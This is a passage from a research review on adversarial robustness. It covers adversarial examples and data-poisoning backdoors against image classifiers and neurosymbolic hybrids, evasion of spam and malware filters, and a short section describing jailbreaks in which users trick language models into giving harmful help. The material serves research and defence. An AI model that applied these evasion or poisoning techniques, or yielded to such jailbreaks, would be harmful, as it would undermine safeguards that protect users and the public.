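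A skeptic could reply that an altered picture is unusual even though it is close to the original. Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar point in 2014 when they compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, which looks convincing on natural data but is exposed as a fake at points that are improbable in that data. Other researchers proposed that adversarial examples lie off the "data manifold", the thin region that natural pictures occupy in the space of all possible images. An altered photograph of a panda could differ very little from the original and still be an image no camera would produce.

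This version fits the evidence better, but models can have the weakness without the cause it proposes. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) describes models trained to tell which of two spheres, one inside the other, a point came from. The models classified most random points correctly, yet most of those points were close to a point they misclassified. These rare errors belonged to the same distribution as the other points.

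### Goodfellow's linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the way that many small changes add up. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

score = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

A positive score means one answer and a negative score means the other. To raise the score, an attacker increases every input that has a positive weight by ε and decreases every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each change pushes the score up, so the total shift is

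ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose a picture has 10,000 inputs, the weights have an average size of 0.01, and ε is 0.03, so that no input changes by more than 3% of its range. The sizes of the weights add up to 100, so the score shifts by 3. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, a shift from −1.5 to +1.5 changes its output from 82% probability for one answer to 82% for the other.

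Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01, they typically shift the score by only

0.03 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.03,

a hundredth as much. This explains why noise is fairly harmless and why large images give an attacker so much to work with. With only 100 inputs and the same weights, even the best attack would shift the score by just 0.03.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of its range, which leaves the digits easy for people to read. They argued that deep networks have the same weakness because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Their one-step attack fools deep networks by treating them as if they were linear.

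A typical network is made of many linear pieces, and the strict form of this account requires a picture and its adversarial version to fall on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a later test in which they fell on different pieces, and in which networks bent more in the adversarial direction than in random ones. But a function made of many short straight pieces can still be nearly straight overall, so a looser version of the account may still be correct.

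### Models other than neural networks

The linear model had no hidden layers, so depth cannot be the cause of the weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a large enough network can in principle represent a function that resists small changes, while a simple linear model cannot. Ordinary training does not push the network toward that function.

Decision trees are a harder case for the skeptics. A tree classifies a picture with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.5. People can read these tests, so a tree is closer to a symbolic system than a neural network is. Yet images designed to fool a neural network may also fool a decision tree, as Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*.

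Marcus can fairly answer that a decision tree that learns from raw pixels also lacks abstractions, and he wrote that every statistical technique suffers when its assumptions fail. The feature claim therefore holds only as a claim about learning from correlations in general. Explicit rules alone do not remove the weakness if they apply to pixels.

### Features that are useful but fragile

The best evidence for the feature claim comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature f as anything that turns a picture x into a number. With two possible labels, y = +1 or y = −1, a feature is useful if

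average of y × f(x) > 0,

which means that it tends to point to the right label. It is also robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each picture. A useful feature that fails this test is fragile, because it helps with ordinary pictures but an attacker can make it point the wrong way.

To find out whether networks use such features, the team built a training set that looks mislabelled. They might slightly alter a picture of a dog until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on the altered pictures and their new labels, and tested it on normal, correctly labelled pictures.

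They chose the false labels in two ways. In one version, they gave each picture a random label. In the other, they gave every picture of a given class the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labeled as cats. They also repeated the experiment with Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad categories.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet pictures |
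|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The bottom row is the most striking, because a network that learned what dogs look like would have learned to call them cats. The new networks must have learned from the tiny alterations, and what they learned also worked on normal pictures. The alterations therefore contained real information about the classes that people cannot see.

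Ilyas and colleagues' account partly favours the skeptics. They argue that nothing makes a classifier rely on visible features, such as ears or a tail, rather than invisible patterns that predict the label just as well. This resembles Marcus's complaint about flat lists. However, the experiment counts against the distance claim, because the fragile features that attackers exploit generalise very well to new pictures, which is why networks learn them.

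The experiment also shows only that networks use these features, not that they lack abstractions. A classifier might recognise ears and still rely partly on a pattern that people can't see. Some fragile features may even be parts of meaningful ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that a network could respond to small but informative details, such as a cat's whiskers, which an attacker can easily change.

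Fragile features also don't explain every attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, successfully repeated the mislabelling experiment, then checked whether adversarial images that fooled one network also affected four others that differed only in their random starting weights. If they did, the attack had probably used features of the data; otherwise, it had found a "bug" in one particular network.

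Bugs accounted for a sizeable share of successful attacks when the changes were very small, while fragile features dominated at larger sizes. In a separate test of attacks built to fool only one network, slightly rotating, cropping or recolouring the image restored the correct answer about 86% of the time. A lack of abstractions is a less natural explanation for a blind spot that disappears when the same design is retrained.

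Ilyas and colleagues concluded that robust models will need "human priors", or assumptions about which features a model should use. This sounds like the skeptics' call for built-in knowledge, but the team's main example of a way to impose such assumptions was adversarial training, which involves no symbols.

### Geometry and overlapping features

Some mathematicians and computer scientists trace the weakness to the number of dimensions in an image. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved that for any classifier of n-by-n-pixel images, a small change can alter the answer for nearly all the images in every class but one. In straight-line distance, the change grows with √n, while the greatest distance between two images grows with n, so the change becomes smaller relative to that distance as images get larger.

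The theorem need not hold for photographs, which are a tiny fraction of all possible images, nearly all of which are meaningless static. If it did hold for photographs, hybrids and people would be vulnerable too. Other proofs assume that the pictures in each class are spread fairly smoothly through the space of images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* by shrinking photographs to several sizes. Contrary to the assumption, real classes occupied very small regions, yet attacks still became easier as resolution rose. The team left open whether the cause is geometry and data or the design of the networks.

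Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric account that is more favorable to the skeptics. They started from random static and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% sure that it belonged to a chosen class. They repeated this to estimate how many independent directions the network's version of the class extends in. The estimate for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class.

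Such a network's category "cat" includes a vast number of images that no person would call a cat, and almost any picture is close to one of the images in the category. This gives a measurable form to Mitchell's charge that networks apply labels without understanding them. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had narrower categories, and those of the most robust network averaged about 250 dimensions. None came close to 10 dimensions, but since all 18 were neural networks, the trend shows that a network can move towards human categories without symbols.

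Another account attributes the weakness to the way networks store features. A network often represents more features than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on toy models and an image classifier suggesting that this interference is at least one cause of the weakness. Natural pictures activate few features at once, which limits the interference. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains that an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produces.

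Those unnatural combinations don't support the distance claim, because under Marcus's 1998 definition a new combination of familiar values lies inside the training space, where he expected networks to succeed.

### Are people fooled?

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether pictures altered to fool neural networks also fool people. They altered pictures to fool ten image classifiers, each with an added layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye. The changes were four times as large as the usual 8/255 limit. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a distracting pattern, and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat or dog.

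As a control, the team turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. People made more mistakes with the adversarial version than with the control, probably by between 4 and 9 percentage points, according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). When neither answer was right, people chose the one the attacker wanted more than half the time. With unlimited time, though, the changes generally did not fool them.

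Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. They showed people two altered copies of the same picture, such as one of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. Even when the attack changed no brightness value by more than 2 out of 255, people picked the copy that had been pushed towards "cat" about 52% of the time, slightly more than chance. A neural network that the attack had not been designed for picked that copy 85.3% of the time. People made few mistakes when they only had to name what was in an altered picture.

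Marcus's remark about the turtle therefore describes ordinary human vision well. People are slightly sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks, but those patterns seldom determine what people see.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports much larger effects from changes designed with an adversarially trained network. When the changes were equal in overall size to shifting every pixel value by about 8% of the brightness range, about 90% of the time people no longer reported the original category. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had little effect. The changes still had to be roughly twice as large to affect people as much as they affected the adversarially trained network.

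It is debatable whether these people were fooled. If nearly everyone sees an altered dog as something else, "dog" may no longer be the right label. Researchers have also never tested people as severely as networks, because an attacker can calculate the most damaging change for a network from its weights, but nobody can do this for a brain. Elsayed and colleagues accept that people with unlimited time might be highly vulnerable to attacks that nobody yet knows how to find.

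In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust networks now see much as people do, as the success of Gaziv and colleagues might suggest. They used 1,008 computer-generated images, each designed to make two robust classifiers disagree, and asked sixty people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers used to make the images agreed with people about half the time.

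That result is less damning than it sounds, because the test guarantees an average of 50%. When two classifiers give opposite answers and a person must choose one, exactly one classifier agrees with the person. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This gap supports the feature claim, because even networks that resist small changes categorize images somewhat differently from people.

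### Does any account cover jailbreaks?

Researchers tested these accounts mainly on image classifiers, where a successful attack makes the model misidentify something. Some jailbreaks are similar, because a computer searches for a string of text that makes the model fail, much as it would search for a pattern of pixels to fool an image classifier. Salvatore and colleagues suspect that language models, like image classifiers, respond confidently to a huge number of meaningless inputs, but they leave this for future work.

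The distance claim fits jailbreaks better than images. A forbidden request drawn in keyboard characters or hidden in computer code is unlike most of the examples used to train the model to refuse. When Howe and colleagues trained models to resist a string at the end of a text, the protection became unreliable once the string moved to the beginning. This matches the pattern Marcus describes, in which models perform well near their training data and fail further from it.

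Other jailbreaks leave the model's understanding intact. A user who claims to be a licensed scientist may state a dangerous request plainly, and the model may spell out the harmful plan in its reasoning, as Gleave observed, and still help. These are failures of judgement about whether to believe the user and which instruction should prevail. Fragile features and high-dimensional geometry do not obviously explain them, and a better concept of a weapon would not necessarily prevent them. Marcus's complaint that nobody can rely on a language model to follow an instruction describes these failures well but does not explain them.

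## Do hybrid models resist attack better than matched neural networks?

Hybrid models have resisted some attacks far better than neural networks with the same vision component, mainly in arithmetic with handwritten digits. They did no better in other tests, and worse in several. Logic helps when it rules out the answer an attacker wants or has enough redundancy to correct the network's mistake, but it does not make the network itself more robust.

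### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison between a hybrid model and a neural network changes only what comes after the visual encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers. The hybrid passes those numbers to fixed rules, while the neural network passes them to more learned layers. Both systems use the same encoder, learn from the same data and face the same attacker. The attacker should know about the rules, since otherwise an attack might fail on the hybrid only because it targets the wrong part.

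Claims of robustness have often preceded such tests. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* (Hakim, Adil and colleagues, 2025), a review of 103 publications, repeats the claim that symbolic knowledge makes systems more robust to noise and small changes, but calls the standardisation of evaluation "nascent". *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods for testing neural and symbolic parts separately only partly suit systems that combine them.

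### Backdoors in DeepProbLog

Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, came close to this standard. They tested DeepProbLog, a programming system that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic. In their addition task, the system receives a picture of one handwritten digit and a second digit, c, as an ordinary number. The network outputs a probability p(z) for each digit z that the picture might show. These digits are the concepts on which the logic works. A fixed program then calculates

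probability of the sum y = total of p(z) over every digit z for which z + c = y.

If the network assigns a 90% probability to the picture showing a 5, and the second digit is 8, the program assigns a 90% probability to the answer 13. The multiplication task works the same way, with z × c in place of z + c.

The plain network had the same encoder, inputs, training data and training procedure as the hybrid, but used learned layers instead of the program. The attacker added a trigger to a tenth of the training pictures and changed their answers, for example to 13. The attacker could not alter the second digit or the rules.

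The team tried four kinds of trigger. BadNet adds a small patch to the image, WaNet warps it slightly, ReFool adds a reflection, and FTrojan hides a faint pattern across the whole image. FTrojan failed against both systems on arithmetic. The table shows the results for BadNet, averaged over five training runs. An attack succeeded if the trigger changed a correct answer to the one the attacker had chosen.

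| Task | Answer the attacker wants | Success on the plain network | Success on the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | 99.9% | 7.9% |
| Addition | 9 | 99.8% | 9.8% |
| Addition | 13 | 99.9% | 10.1% |
| Multiplication | 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Multiplication | 1 | 80.1% | 8.2% |
| Multiplication | 13 | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| Multiplication | 24 | 80.7% | 10.0% |
| Multiplication | 81 | 80.1% | 7.3% |

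The plain network's lower figures in multiplication varied enormously between runs, which is consistent with a backdoor that worked almost perfectly in three or four runs out of five and failed in the rest. WaNet and ReFool produced the same pattern on the hybrid, succeeding less than 10% of the time in addition but more than 90% of the time when the target was a product of 0. The hybrid was also slightly more accurate than the plain network on ordinary pictures, so it did not trade accuracy for resistance.

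### The most that the logic permits

Corallo and colleagues explain these results with a quantity they call reachability, the largest success rate that the rules allow for a given target:

reachability of t = the largest value, over all digits z, of the share of cases in which z and c together give t.

The formula takes one z at a time because the network never receives the second digit as input. A trigger can make the network classify a picture as a 3, for example, but it can't make the network output whichever digit would suit the value of c.

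Suppose the second digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. If the target product is 0, the attack can succeed every time, because zero times anything is 0 and the network only has to classify every triggered picture as 0. A product of 24 requires 3 × 8, 4 × 6, 6 × 4 or 8 × 3. If the network always classifies the picture as 3, 4, 6 or 8, only one value of the second digit gives 24, so the attack succeeds one time in ten. A product of 13 is impossible because no two digits multiply to 13. When the task is to add the digits, each classification of the picture gives the target sum for at most one value of the second digit, so the attack can succeed at most about 10% of the time for any sum.

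The detailed results for 24 fit this account. The attack succeeded 13.7% of the time when the second digit was 3, 33.1% when it was 4, 36.7% when it was 6, 14.4% when it was 8, and never otherwise. The network apparently classified some triggered pictures as 3, some as 4, some as 6 and some as 8, the four useful digits. Since it could classify each picture as only one digit, the attack succeeded in about one case in ten overall.

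The hybrid could still have been wrong often despite the low success rate, because an attack counts as a success only if the model gives the wrong sum that the attacker chose. If a trigger makes a 2 look like a 4, for example, the sum is wrong whatever the second digit is, but it may not be the attacker's sum. The hybrid's encoder did learn the trigger. With only 1% of the training data poisoned, triggered pictures formed their own cluster in its output, sooner than in the plain network.

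The protection in arithmetic also depends heavily on a trusted input, one that the attacker cannot alter. An attacker who controlled both digits could make the system read them as 5 and 8 and get 13 every time. The plain network received the same trusted digit but had no rules forcing it to use that digit, so it could learn to answer 13 whenever the trigger appeared.

### Clothing, driving and any wrong answer

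The rules were looser in the clothing task. The system received a picture of one item and the name of another, and had to identify the pictured item. The rules allowed only answers that suited the same season as the named item and went on a different part of the body.

The BadNet attack succeeded at least 99.4% of the time on the plain network. On the hybrid it succeeded 81.6% of the time when the target was a bag, 81.5% for trousers, 58.8% for a T-shirt and 56.7% for an ankle boot. A bag is compatible with everything except another bag, so the rules seldom blocked the attack for that target. A T-shirt is compatible with four of the ten kinds of item, and in those cases the attack almost always worked.

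In the driving task, the network estimated from a picture of a traffic scene whether each of 21 statements about the scene was true. The logic used these estimates to decide whether the car could go forward, stop, turn left or turn right. All the information came from the picture, so the system had no trusted input.

| Action the attacker wants | BadNet success on the plain network | BadNet success on the hybrid |
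|---|---|---|
| Forward | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| Stop | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| No action | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Forward and stop together | 99.7% | 0.0% |

The logic completely blocked the contradictory command to go forward and stop at the same time. But a harmful command can be logically consistent, so the logic did almost nothing to prevent the attacker from making the car drive forward when it should have stopped, which would be much more dangerous.

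An attacker who wants any wrong answer has even more freedom. Corallo and colleagues tested this case by training the systems to give the next answer on the list whenever the trigger appeared. Each cell gives the attack's success rate on the plain network, then on the hybrid.

| Task | BadNet | WaNet | ReFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 98.4% / 92.6% | 55.6% / 86.4% | 82.0% / 83.2% |
| Multiplication | 79.8% / 51.6% | 83.3% / 0.6% | 91.2% / 12.7% |
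| Clothing | 99.7% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 73.8% | 97.6% / 76.3% |
| Driving | 94.6% / 95.7% | 44.1% / 42.9% | 83.2% / 81.5% |

The attack was a poor test of the hybrid's apparent strength in multiplication. In the addition task, reading the picture as the next digit up raises the sum by one. In multiplication, if the second digit is 4, every possible answer is a multiple of 4, so no misreading of the first digit can raise the answer by one. An attacker could instead have used the backdoor for 0, which worked 99.9% of the time and gave a wrong answer each time.

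The attacker in these experiments could poison the data but did not know how either system worked. An attacker who knew the rules could calculate reachability and pick the best target in advance. Corallo and colleagues add that an attacker who could also poison the labels for the concepts, such as the individual digits, might bypass the logic altogether.

### Attacks on finished models

In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker more knowledge. They used Scallop, a programming language for hybrids that can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the final answer of the whole system, including its rules. The attacker could therefore use projected gradient descent against the whole system. The plain and hybrid versions shared the same basic network design.

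The study reports the share of accuracy that each attack destroyed. The accuracy that remained is therefore

accuracy under attack = ordinary accuracy × (1 − share destroyed).

The team trained several versions of each hybrid, varying how many possible lines of reasoning Scallop considered. The table uses the version that did best under attack.

| Task | Plain, no attack | Plain, attacked | Hybrid, no attack | Hybrid, attacked |
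|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three handwritten digits | 97.5% | 79.9% | 97.8% | 91.3% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 66.9% | 98.5% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 77.2% | 2.2% | 71.3% | 4.1% |
| Identify leaves | 86.3% | 34.5% | 80.9% | 26.0% |
| Pathfinder (is there a path between two dots?) | 72.6% | 20.8% | 72.7% | 2.1% |
| Recognise spoken words | 86.2% | 29.0% | 85.5% | 16.2% |

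The digit tasks are the best evidence for the skeptics' remedy. A plain network has to learn to read digits and to add or count them, and an attacker can exploit mistakes in either skill. The hybrid's arithmetic is exact, so the attacker has to make it misread a digit. Both systems did well without an attack, so ordinary accuracy alone doesn't explain the hybrid's lead. That lead was far larger when the task was to add five digits, but the plain network was right only 28.3% of the time on that task even without an attack, so the comparison is weak evidence about robustness.

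The results for photographs are much less encouraging. The CIFAR-10 hybrid recognised eleven concepts, such as "has wheels" and "is mammal", and used a table to turn them into a class. It was about two percentage points more accurate than the plain network under attack but six points less accurate on ordinary pictures. With nearly the same limit on the attacker's changes, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network has about 44% accuracy under attack without any symbolic part.

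The hybrids for leaves and speech also identified meaningful concepts as an intermediate step. One identified the shape, edge and texture of a leaf, and the other the sounds in a word. Both lost more accuracy under attack than the plain networks did. The explicit concepts gave no protection when an attacker could change the network's estimates of them.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

The hybrid did worst in Pathfinder because it had learned a reasoning shortcut. A system does this when it satisfies its rules and gives the right answers but attaches the wrong meanings to its concepts. Suppose a car must brake if there is a red light or another car in front. A network that always confused the two would still brake at the right times, so the mistake would not show in its final answers.

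A hybrid can learn shortcuts because designers often train it only on final answers. In Pathfinder, the network was supposed to output where the dots were and which points were connected. Richards and colleagues plotted its outputs and found that it instead produced the same imaginary circuit for every image and switched one dot on or off to signal yes or no. The rules then correctly determined whether this imaginary path was complete, but the network had in effect already classified the image, as an ordinary classifier would.

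The shortcut left accuracy unchanged at about 73%, but an attack removed at least 97% of that accuracy, compared with 71% for the plain network. One example cannot establish that shortcuts generally make hybrids easier to attack, but it does show that adding logic does not guarantee that a network learns the intended abstractions, as the skeptics had hoped it would. Hybrids still have the advantage that people can inspect their intermediate concepts and find the problem.

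### Rules can spread a mistake or correct it

A correct rule applied to correct concepts can still make an attack worse. *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2020) gives an example with two pictures of digits from 1 to 4 that always add up to 5. The first shows a 1, and the network is 90% sure of it. The second shows a 4, but so unclearly that the network gives each digit a probability of about 25%, with 4 very slightly ahead.

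Without the rule, the system answers (1, 4) with only 23% confidence. The rule limits it to pairs that add up to 5, which raises its confidence in (1, 4) to 90%. An attacker then alters the first picture so that the network assigns a 90% probability to it being a 2. Without the rule, the system now answers (2, 4), so only the first digit is wrong. With the rule, it answers (2, 3) with 90% confidence, and both digits are wrong.

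This is a worked example rather than an experiment, but it identifies a real difficulty. The rule uses the clear picture as evidence about the unclear one, which helps unless an attacker controls the clear picture. One network can then pass on its mistakes even if another is protected.

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) studies systems in which a neural network recognises attributes such as colour and shape. A probabilistic circuit, which learns how attributes and classes go together, then uses the recognised attributes to work out the class. The paper proves that the robustness of the whole system depends only on the network that recognises the attributes, so the circuit neither helps nor hurts.

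They then changed how the system combines the two parts. Suppose that a no-entry sign is red and circular and has a slash, and that an attacker makes the network see blue instead of red. No sign in the system's repertoire is blue and circular with a slash, but the no-entry sign is the closest match. The new method accepts the match if the number of wrong attributes is at most

r = (d − 1) / 2, rounded down,

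where d is the smallest number of attributes that separates any two classes. Error-correcting codes in telecommunications use the same principle. If every pair of classes differs in at least five attributes, two errors still leave the true class closest.

One test required the system to add five handwritten digits, with each digit counted as an attribute. When an attacker tried to change one digit at a time, with a fairly large limit of 0.11, the original method's accuracy fell below 40%, while the new method's stayed above 80%. But the researchers allowed only combinations of digits that differed enough from one another for correction to work. The advantage also tended to shrink when the attacker targeted more digits than the method could correct.

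Many real categories do not have this much redundancy. In the CIFAR-10 hybrid, the only difference between a cat and a dog was "has retractable claws", so one wrong concept could make the model confuse them. Real traffic signs with four attributes were also difficult. An attack on one attribute changed others, because the network had learned to rely on combinations such as white diamonds. On these signs, the new method did no better than the original one, and both lost their lead over other concept-based models as the attacks grew stronger. Adversarial training of the network restored that lead. Chen and Zhao's main comparisons were with other concept-based models, so they do not show how the method compares with a matched plain network.

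### Extra detectors and certificates

Some designers add rules to an existing classifier as a cross-check. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) combines a road-sign classifier with detectors for shapes and other features. One rule is that a stop sign must be an octagon. As in R²-Guard, each rule has a weight, and here the main classifier has one too. Suppose the classifier has a weight of 1 and reports a stop sign, while the octagon rule has a weight of 2 and the shape detector finds no octagon. The probability of a stop sign is then e¹ / (e¹ + e²), or 27%, so an attacker has to fool the shape detector as well as the classifier.

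Gürel and colleagues report that their system resisted several kinds of attack better than adversarially trained classifiers, including attacks made with full knowledge of the models. But their mathematical guarantee assumes that the detectors make mistakes independently. An attack that fools each of two detectors 30% of the time fools both only 9% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time if the same pictures fool both. Szegedy and colleagues had found that networks trained on different data share some weaknesses, so independence is a strong assumption. The system also has detectors that a single classifier lacks, and part of its advantage may come from them rather than from the rules.

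Other researchers try to prove that a hybrid is robust instead of only testing it against attacks they can think of. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, calculated how far an attack could shift the final answer of a system that combines several networks with weighted rules. On pictures of primates, they could guarantee the result more than 50% of the time even when an attacker targeted half of the networks, and reported stronger guarantees than for a single network. But they chose the targeted networks at random, and a real attacker would probably pick the most useful ones.

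*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster way to check whether hybrids resist attack. The method converts the rules into additions, subtractions and multiplications and attaches them to the network. It then calculates the lowest and highest value each output could take if every pixel varied within the limit ε. If the lowest value for the right answer is above the highest for every other answer, no permitted attack can change the result.

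They first checked a system that adds handwritten digits, with ε = 0.001. They could prove robustness for 90.6% of sums of two digits, 86.1% of sums of three, 81.2% of sums of four and 76.7% of sums of five. These rates are close to what we would expect if each digit had about a 95% chance of being secure, since 0.95² is 90% and 0.95⁵ is 77%. Misreading a single digit makes the sum wrong, so each added digit gives the attacker another target.

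They also checked a driving system made of two networks. One looked for red lights and cars in front, and the other chose whether to accelerate or brake. The rules required the system to brake for either hazard.

| Largest change to each pixel value (ε) | Share of scenes proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.00% |

A score of 0% means the method could not prove any scene safe, not that an attack succeeded on every scene. The estimates are deliberately pessimistic, and Manginas and colleagues expect that training the networks to be easier to verify would allow much larger values of ε. Still, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the usual limit of 8/255 is about 31 times the ε at which the method could prove no scene safe. The study did not include a plain network, so it cannot show whether the rules helped.

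Even a successful proof would guarantee only that the chosen action was consistent with what the other network detected, not that the detection was correct.

### The size of the tests

All of these image and speech experiments used small systems. The CIFAR-10 network in the Scallop study was a ResNet18, which has about 11 million weights, and both networks in the driving system had six layers. The logic was also simple, but exact calculations about it can still be very slow. Manginas and colleagues used an exact method for the rules that, with ε set to 0.01, could not verify a single five-digit sum in 72 hours.

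Language models have made larger hybrids practical. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) used language models to translate problems into formal logic and a theorem prover to solve them. When the researchers altered the problems to contradict ordinary facts, the hybrid's accuracy changed by less than 5%, while that of most purely neural methods changed by more than 10%. But the neural methods were generally more accurate on both the original and altered problems. The researchers also didn't choose the changes to cause failure, so the study tested brittleness in ordinary use rather than resistance to attack.

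None of these studies compared a frontier-scale hybrid with a matched neural network under an adaptive attack. Some much larger systems also count as hybrids if the term is defined broadly, such as game programs that combine a neural network with search, and language-model agents that use software tools.

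## How do hand-written rules and explicit search hold up against an adversary?

Hand-written rules hold up well when they enforce something people can define exactly, such as who may open a file. They do badly when they are used to detect something people recognise but can't define, such as spam. Explicit search makes a neural network harder to exploit, but attackers have still beaten superhuman Go programs that combine a neural network with search.

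### Brittle expert systems

Brittleness was a standard complaint about symbolic AI long before deep learning. The expert systems of the 1980s applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists in a narrow field, such as medical diagnosis. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, named brittleness and the labour involved as the two main obstacles to building large programs. They quoted a 1983 definition by John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who wrote that expert systems were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually did not "recognize their own limitations".

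Lenat and colleagues argued that people cope with the unexpected by falling back on more general knowledge. A doctor with no rule for a case can still borrow ideas from another field, for instance by treating the disease as an enemy to contain. To give programs the same resource, the Cyc team planned to spend a decade building a huge store of everyday facts and rules of thumb. A much later article from the Cyc side, Cognitive World's *Sometimes the Veneer of Intelligence is Not Enough*, reported that the store held 15 million items, such as the rule that if you own something, you own its parts, but still described brittleness as a problem to be solved.

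Symbolic systems still had a reputation for weak robustness in 2021, when *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems* (Yu, Yang and colleagues) listed it as one of their disadvantages and listed strong robustness as an advantage of neural systems. Skeptics usually claim the reverse. "Robustness" here probably means tolerance of messy data, since the survey does not discuss attackers at that point.

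Expert systems typically failed when an ordinary case fell just outside their rules. An engineer who noticed the failure could add a rule, which left fewer gaps for ordinary users to find by accident. An adversary looks for gaps on purpose, needs only one, and can look again after every repair. Adding rules is therefore a better remedy for the brittleness of 1980s expert systems than for deliberate attacks.

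### Malware, web attacks and spam

Rule-based programs have faced real adversaries for decades in computer security. The simplest antivirus programs look for signatures, which are sequences of bytes copied from known malicious software. They reliably catch exact copies, so attackers change the bytes without changing what the program does, for example by encrypting each copy with a different key and adding a short routine to decrypt it. Software can automate this, which lets attackers produce new versions with almost no effort. The defender has to obtain a sample, write a new signature and distribute it.

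Rule-based web filters check requests to a website for signs of an attack, such as fragments of database commands. An attacker can write the same command with different capitals, extra comments or another encoding. The attack gets through if the filter does not recognise the new form but the server behind it does. Finding such a form mostly takes trial and error, which the attacker can do in private if the rules are public.

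Spammers use similar tricks. A rule that blocks every message containing "Viagra" misses "vi@gra". Many email services therefore adopted filters that learn from examples, and spammers learned to evade those as well. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) tested two such filters on messages labelled by Hotmail users. Both were linear classifiers, which add up the weights of the words in a message and block it if the total passes a threshold. Words typical of ordinary email have negative weights.

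An attacker can leave the sales pitch unchanged and add innocent words until the message's total score falls below the spam filter's threshold. Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that a typical blocked message scored 1 above the threshold. If each added word had a weight of −0.01, 100 words would be enough.

Adding random dictionary words to spam backfired, because spammers had used them so often that the filters associated them with spam. Words much more common in news reports or online discussions than in spam worked far better. With the best list for each filter, adding fewer than 150 words got half of the blocked spam through.

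An attacker who could send test messages needed only 30 words. The attacker starts with one accepted message and one blocked message, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. This message is barely over the threshold. The attacker then adds single words to it, and any word that gets it accepted is a good one.

The more accurate filter let through 31% less spam than the other when both wrongly blocked 10% of ordinary email. It was not clearly safer, though, because it gave some words much larger negative weights, which made those words more useful to an attacker. Frequent retraining helped in preliminary tests. Neither filter had hidden layers, so these failures are further evidence that the weakness is not peculiar to deep networks, but they are not evidence about hand-written rules.

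### Exact rules and fuzzy concepts

Filters for spam, malware and web attacks each approximate a concept that has no exact definition. Whether a message is spam depends partly on whether the recipient wanted it, and the same software can be used to repair a system or attack it. Any practical set of rules will let some unwanted messages through, and the attacker only has to find one. Lenat and colleagues saw this difficulty in 1985, when they wrote that detailed specifications had been of little use in AI because the field deals with "ill-structured problems".

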